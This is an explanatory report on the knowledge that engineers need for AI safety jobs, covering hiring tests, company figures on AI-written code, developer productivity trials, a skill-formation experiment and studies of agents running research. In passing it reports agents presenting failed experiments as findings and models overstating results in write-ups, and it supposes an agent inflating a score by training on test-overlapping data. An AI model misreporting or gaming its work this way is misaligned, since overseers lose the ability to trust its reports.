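Employers' tests show what they consider essential better than courses do, because employers lose good candidates if a test is too hard or irrelevant. Apollo Research's *We’re hiring* describes the hiring process in unusual detail. Staff first review the CV and a few written answers, then hold a 30-minute call about the candidate's experience and motivation. Candidates then do a take-home task of two to two and a half hours, followed by typically three one-hour interviews. Together, the call, task and interviews take about six hours.

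In its advertisement for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, Apollo promises no interviews in the style of LeetCode, a website of short programming puzzles that many technology companies use as a model for their tests. The technical interviews stay close to the actual work, and Apollo suggests preparing by building evaluations of language-model agents in Inspect. It gives the same advice in its advertisement for a *Backend Software Engineer* and describes nearly the same stages, including a final interview with the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. Apollo therefore seems to want its software engineers to understand how evaluations are built, even though it listed experience with them only as a bonus.

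ARENA used a LeetCode-style coding test for its seventh round, so an engineer could have to practise algorithm puzzles to get into the course and never need them for the job.

Apollo's hiring page also describes technical candidates who are fluent in fine-tuning language models and training them with reinforcement learning. This description goes well beyond the requirements in its 2025 advertisements for software engineers and probably refers to people who run experiments. For engineers applying for a tools job there, the advertisement for that job is a better guide.

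METR's hiring process may include a coding test, one or more take-home tasks, technical interviews, behavioural interviews and an in-person work trial. A work trial is more demanding for candidates, who may have to take time off from another job, but it lets the employer see how they handle an unclear task and respond to criticism. Hiring managers say these qualities are hard to judge from a CV.

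Tests of ML knowledge are most likely where the job involves experiments, as at DeepMind. The 2022 guide draws on its author's conversations with research scientists or engineers at most of the organisations doing experimental safety work, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Redwood Research. They all said that a sign of a strong engineer was being able to read a recent paper and implement it efficiently. The guide's author also believed that Redwood looked for people who could write a transformer from scratch.

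That kind of evidence is harder to interpret now that a coding agent can produce a working transformer in minutes. Google DeepMind's safety team allows agents in its engineering interviews, but other employers may have different rules for take-home tasks, so it is safest to ask before starting. Where agents are allowed, producing working code presumably counts for less than explaining it, spotting the agent's mistakes and deciding what to test next. Participants in the eighth ARENA round seem to have noticed the change, since working with coding agents was among the topics they most often asked the organisers to add.

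### Knowledge needed for each role

The table draws on the courses, tests, job advertisements and engineers' accounts. It describes typical jobs, so if a specific advertisement differs from it, the advertisement is a better guide to that job.

| Role | Knowledge needed before applying | Knowledge usually learnt on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure engineer | Cloud systems or computing clusters; often no ML | How training and serving use GPUs |
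| Frontend or full-stack engineer | Production web development, usually with some Python; a user's sense of how models behave | What researchers look for in transcripts and ratings |
| Security engineer | Production code, secure cloud systems | How agents behave in sandboxes, attacks on evaluation systems |
| Evaluation software engineer | Production Python; ideally a small agent evaluation built in Inspect | Scoring rules, differences between models, the risks being tested |
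| Data engineer | Data processing and basic statistics; fine-tuning if the job includes experiments | How to define and recognise a bad example |
| ML engineer | Working ML knowledge, experience with large distributed systems | The employer's own training and serving systems |
| Research engineer on a software-heavy team | Strong software engineering; familiarity with PyTorch helps | Transformers in depth, how to design an experiment |
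| Research engineer who trains models | Working ML knowledge, shown by a reproduced paper or a similar project | The team's methods, research taste |
| Research scientist | Working ML knowledge and original research, often a doctorate | The employer's tools and largest models |
| Theoretical alignment researcher | Proof-based maths or theoretical computer science, and long thought about alignment | The details of one research programme |

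## What workplace data and experiments show about AI-written code

Coding agents can now write much of the code that bootcamps teach and employers test. How much this changes what an engineer needs to know depends on how much of the job was writing code, and on whether someone who couldn't have written the code can tell if it is right. Companies have published records of how much code AI writes, engineers have estimated how much time it saves them, and researchers have run experiments that compare people working with and without AI. The results often seem to conflict, mostly because they measure different things.

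### What company records count

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer had contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the company doesn't define a contribution.

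Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic depends on which code is counted. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code going into its production codebase, and its leadership estimated over 90% if scripts and experimental code were included. The broader count treats a line in a script that somebody runs once the same as a line in the software that serves Claude to the public. If the September figure includes such scripts, it may be no higher than June's. Either way, the change is large, because Claude's share of production code was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

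The amount of code is an even rougher guide. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. An increase from eight times to 45 times within a quarter is hard to believe if both figures count the same thing, though some of the increase could be real.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated what the eightfold rise meant for research. All the economic models he used implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as compact as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise is only fourfold. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's own estimate was lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote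 in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR reviewed that report in November and thought it understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's other well-known figure is its September estimate that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced this estimate by rating the work. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) explains that the 26% is the share they placed at a level called AL4 on the company's scale, and that Claude took part in some way in more than 90%. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that the company will publish such measures regularly. The trend may be more informative than any one figure, provided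 the models don't change their rating standards.

Both the code figure and the research figure cover the whole company. The safety teams are a small part of it and could be above or below the average. A research engineer on an alignment team writes many short scripts for single experiments, which agents are good at writing. An engineer who maintains a live safeguard may check each change more slowly, because a mistake could block thousands of customers or let a dangerous answer through.

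OpenAI's record is different because outsiders can inspect some of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work. Nobody can do that much by hand in a day, but the contributor may have begun some of the work earlier, and the estimates depend on how accurately the models predict programming time.

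Agents are now also used for work well beyond ordinary software. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says its researchers use its GPT-5.6 Sol model to debug and optimise training systems and to run experiments. Those tasks used to require a specialist in large-scale training.

### What engineers say about their own work

For a study published in December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code. According to a summary, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, staff used Claude in 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

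Staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help was work they would not otherwise have done. If Claude was involved in 60% of all work, about 16% of the total (0.27 × 0.6) would not have been done without it. This helps explain how output can rise much faster than workloads fall. So some of the extra code does jobs that nobody had thought worth an engineer's time.

The year-on-year comparison is weak. Staff who filled in Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, had to remember how much they had used AI twelve months earlier and choose a band 20 percentage points wide. The first question asked for their name, and staff might hesitate to tell their employer, which sells Claude, that Claude doesn't help them much.

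The same employees also had worries, which they had no commercial reason to invent. They feared that without practice they would lose the technical skills they needed to supervise Claude, and some were uncertain about their careers. Anthropic's engineers have since moved further towards directing and reviewing, so they probably get even less practice at writing code by hand.

METR (2026) surveyed technical workers more widely and reported the results in May. The workers' median estimates were that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both can be right if coding is only part of the job. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. If an agent makes the coding three times as fast, it takes 5.3 hours, and the week's work takes 29.3. The engineer can then do 40/29.3, or about 1.4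 times as much. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the engineer could do only 40/24, or about 1.7 times as much.

In that example, the engineer's 24 hours of work other than coding rise from 60% to 82% of their time. This work includes agreeing on what to build, choosing experiments, reading results and explaining them to colleagues. Checking the agent's code would also take some of the saved time. The change benefits engineers who are good at these other tasks and most hurts those hired mainly to type Python loops quickly and accurately.

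METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of anyone in the survey. They may have been more cautious because METR had already shown how badly developers can misjudge the effect of AI on their speed.

### Two trials of developers' speed

METR ran a randomised experiment on AI-assisted coding between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

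The slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The developers knew their projects so well that an early 2025 model could add little to their knowledge, and they had to spend time reading and correcting its code. The gap between how fast they thought they worked and their measured speed is more relevant today, because it is a reason to doubt every self-reported speedup, including those in the Anthropic and METR surveys.

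METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against reading the 18% as proof of a productivity boost, because METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial or withheld tasks they expected it to help with. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but does not affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds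 up, the experiment covers the remaining seven, and the measured saving is 14%.

Agents also make it hard to measure how much time a developer spends on a task. METR (2026) noted that many developers now run several agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks during the same hour, each task takes an hour by the clock but perhaps 20 minutes of the developer's attention, including time spent switching between tasks. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, but its experiment could not establish by how much.

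### Learning an unfamiliar tool with AI

The developers in METR's first trial were experts in their own code, but engineers moving into AI safety have to learn new tools, often PyTorch or Inspect. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a paper from a research programme that Anthropic funds, reports an experiment more relevant to them. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do many things at once. Inspect uses the same style of programming to handle many simultaneous model requests.

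After a ten-minute warm-up, participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that had access to their code and could write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which had 14 questions according to DevClass (2026). It focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, because people need these skills to oversee AI-written code.

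The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference that would arise by chance only about once in a hundred such experiments. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant mattered more than whether they had one. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

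| How the participant used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
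| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI, while the other twelve averaged 33%. The researchers don't claim that the patterns caused the scores. The groups are tiny, and people who ask follow-up questions may learn more anyway. Those who gave their errors to the assistant were the slowest and scored worst, plausibly because they missed practising what the quiz tested. Participants without AI got that practice because they ran into more errors in their use of Trio and had to work out why.

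A better model would probably change the speed result, since today's agents could finish both features in a few minutes, but there is no obvious reason why it would improve learning. An engineer who watches an agent produce correct code on the first attempt meets even fewer errors than the participants did. The researchers also tested people straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would catch up after a few weeks on the job.

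Other evidence supports the same conclusion less directly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more like AI-assisted practice improved more slowly, except those who had been on teams for elite contests. Nobody assigned these users to practise with AI, so the slower ones may have differed in other ways. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview, finds that experiments repeatedly show better performance with AI, followed by unchanged or weaker performance without it. It also reports that nobody has shown AI to be eroding learning on a large scale. Company records count what people produce with AI, so they can't show how well those people could still work without it.

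A finished set of exercises is therefore now poor evidence of a newcomer's working ML knowledge, even to the newcomer. Someone who had an agent write a transformer can test their understanding by breaking it, for example by letting the model use later tokens, and predicting how the loss will change before they run it.

### Can agents choose the experiments too?

If agents write the code, engineers might still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models make these decisions on eight new research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, each with a score to improve. The model under test could not write code itself. It described an experiment in words, a second model (always Claude Opus 4.8) ran it on one GPU and reported the result, and the first model chose what to try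 next. This setup separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read about their task before starting. The experts used the same coding model but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for it.

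The main measure is the GPU time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the GPU time the model needs to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what took the best expert 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the ratio varied enormously between tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the ratio for the best available models has doubled about every three months.

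This result is a concern for anyone who hoped to rely on their judgement about experiments while agents do the programming. However, the model did not win through originality. The researchers labelled 540 of the models' submissions and found no entirely new component in any of them. Most of the good ones combined known techniques. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so they had no advantage in originality on these tasks.

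The strongest experts did have an advantage in deciding whether a result was real. They first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training run with different random starting values, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run. Suppose the score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and a new method scores one point higher in a single run. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is 0.8 × √2 = 1.1 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. With five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.8 × √(2/5) = 0.5 points. An average improvement of one point would then be about twice the standard error, which is much more convincing. An engineer needs only basic statistics to ask for the extra runs, but has to know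 that training is noisy enough to need them.

The tasks were also tidier than most research. In a further test on four of them, the researchers hid the scoring method, so models had to build their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with had known the scoring method. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly made its tests from its own training data, and they often predicted the real score badly. In safety research, a good measure of what matters, such as whether a model is deceptive, is often the hardest part to produce.

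Two other studies gave agents less tidy problems, and the agents did much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The overall scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

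The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions close to those the human authors had chosen. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, some made by hand, and presented the failures as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

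Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got much the same failures. Opus 4.8 is older than the best model in *TasteVal*, but Jaffe and Sherburn tested it too, and its ratio of 0.84 was not far below that of the best human experts. The model was nearly as good as an expert at improving a given score, but it could not produce an acceptable paper when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. This suggests that the studies' results differ largely because the tasks were different, not just because the model was older.

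In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported testing whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are not a clean test of invention.

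These limits may not last. Anthropic has compared Claude's choices of next step with those of its researchers at difficult points in real projects. The share of cases in which Claude's choice held up against the researcher's rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test covered decisions within projects that people had already chosen, so it is closer to *TasteVal* than to the work of Kirgis and colleagues.

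### A lower entry bar, or a higher one

Some people conclude from evidence like this that a good software engineer can start sooner, because agents supply the ML knowledge that newcomers lack. Others conclude that engineers need more understanding than before, because they now have to judge code instead of writing it.

The first view is well supported when the goal is to produce working software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People usually decided what to do, and Claude decided how to do it. People from every major occupation, many of whom presumably had little training in programming, managed to do what they set out to do on coding tasks.

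Reproducing research has also become easier. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code on its data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Employers have long treated reproducing a paper as a sign of working ML knowledge. Rerunning the original code is easier than rebuilding a method from its description, but engineers now need much less ML knowledge to get a first working version of either.

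But a coding session counts as a success when people get what they wanted, and they may have missed a fault that they didn't know to look for. In the same study, people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude for each instruction. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers about what AI lets them do, likewise reports that AI can supply skills for work it can't reliably judge, so developers have to provide the judgement. Giving instructions also takes skill. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), developers at every level of experience had trouble writing good instruction files for agents. One realised halfway through a task that they had forgotten to specify what kind of value a function should return.

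Which view is right for a given task depends mostly on how easily someone can spot a wrong result. The table applies this test to safety organisations' work. The judgements in the last column are inferences, because none of these experiments took place in a safety team.

| Task | How a mistake would show | Effect of agents on the ML an engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A page for reading transcripts | Researchers see that it doesn't work | Less |
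| A faster data pipeline | Its output differs from the old one's | Less, if somebody makes the comparison |
| Connecting a new model to an evaluation | Some faults cause errors, others quietly lower the score | Less to start, about the same to finish |
| Reproducing a paper | The numbers don't match, for any of several reasons | Less to start, about the same to finish |
| Comparing two training methods | Only in repeated runs or a close look at the data | As much as before, or more |
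| Choosing what a safety test should measure | Perhaps not until a model misbehaves in use | More, along with judgement about the risk |

If an agent connects a new model to an evaluation and counts crashed runs as failures, a programmer with no ML knowledge can catch the mistake by asking how crashes are handled. But if the agent fine-tunes a model on examples that overlap with the test, the score rises as intended, and only an engineer with some working ML knowledge is likely to be suspicious. Hiring managers have observed that senior engineers get more out of agents than juniors do. This fits both cases, since senior engineers have seen more ways for a program to run without errors and still give wrong results.

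None of these failures came from a lack of ML theory, such as proofs about errors on unseen data. The agents in the open-ended studies needed to use larger datasets, start again more readily and report their results more honestly. Fable 5.1 needed to repeat its training runs. An engineer who had debugged a few training runs by hand could have pointed out much of this.
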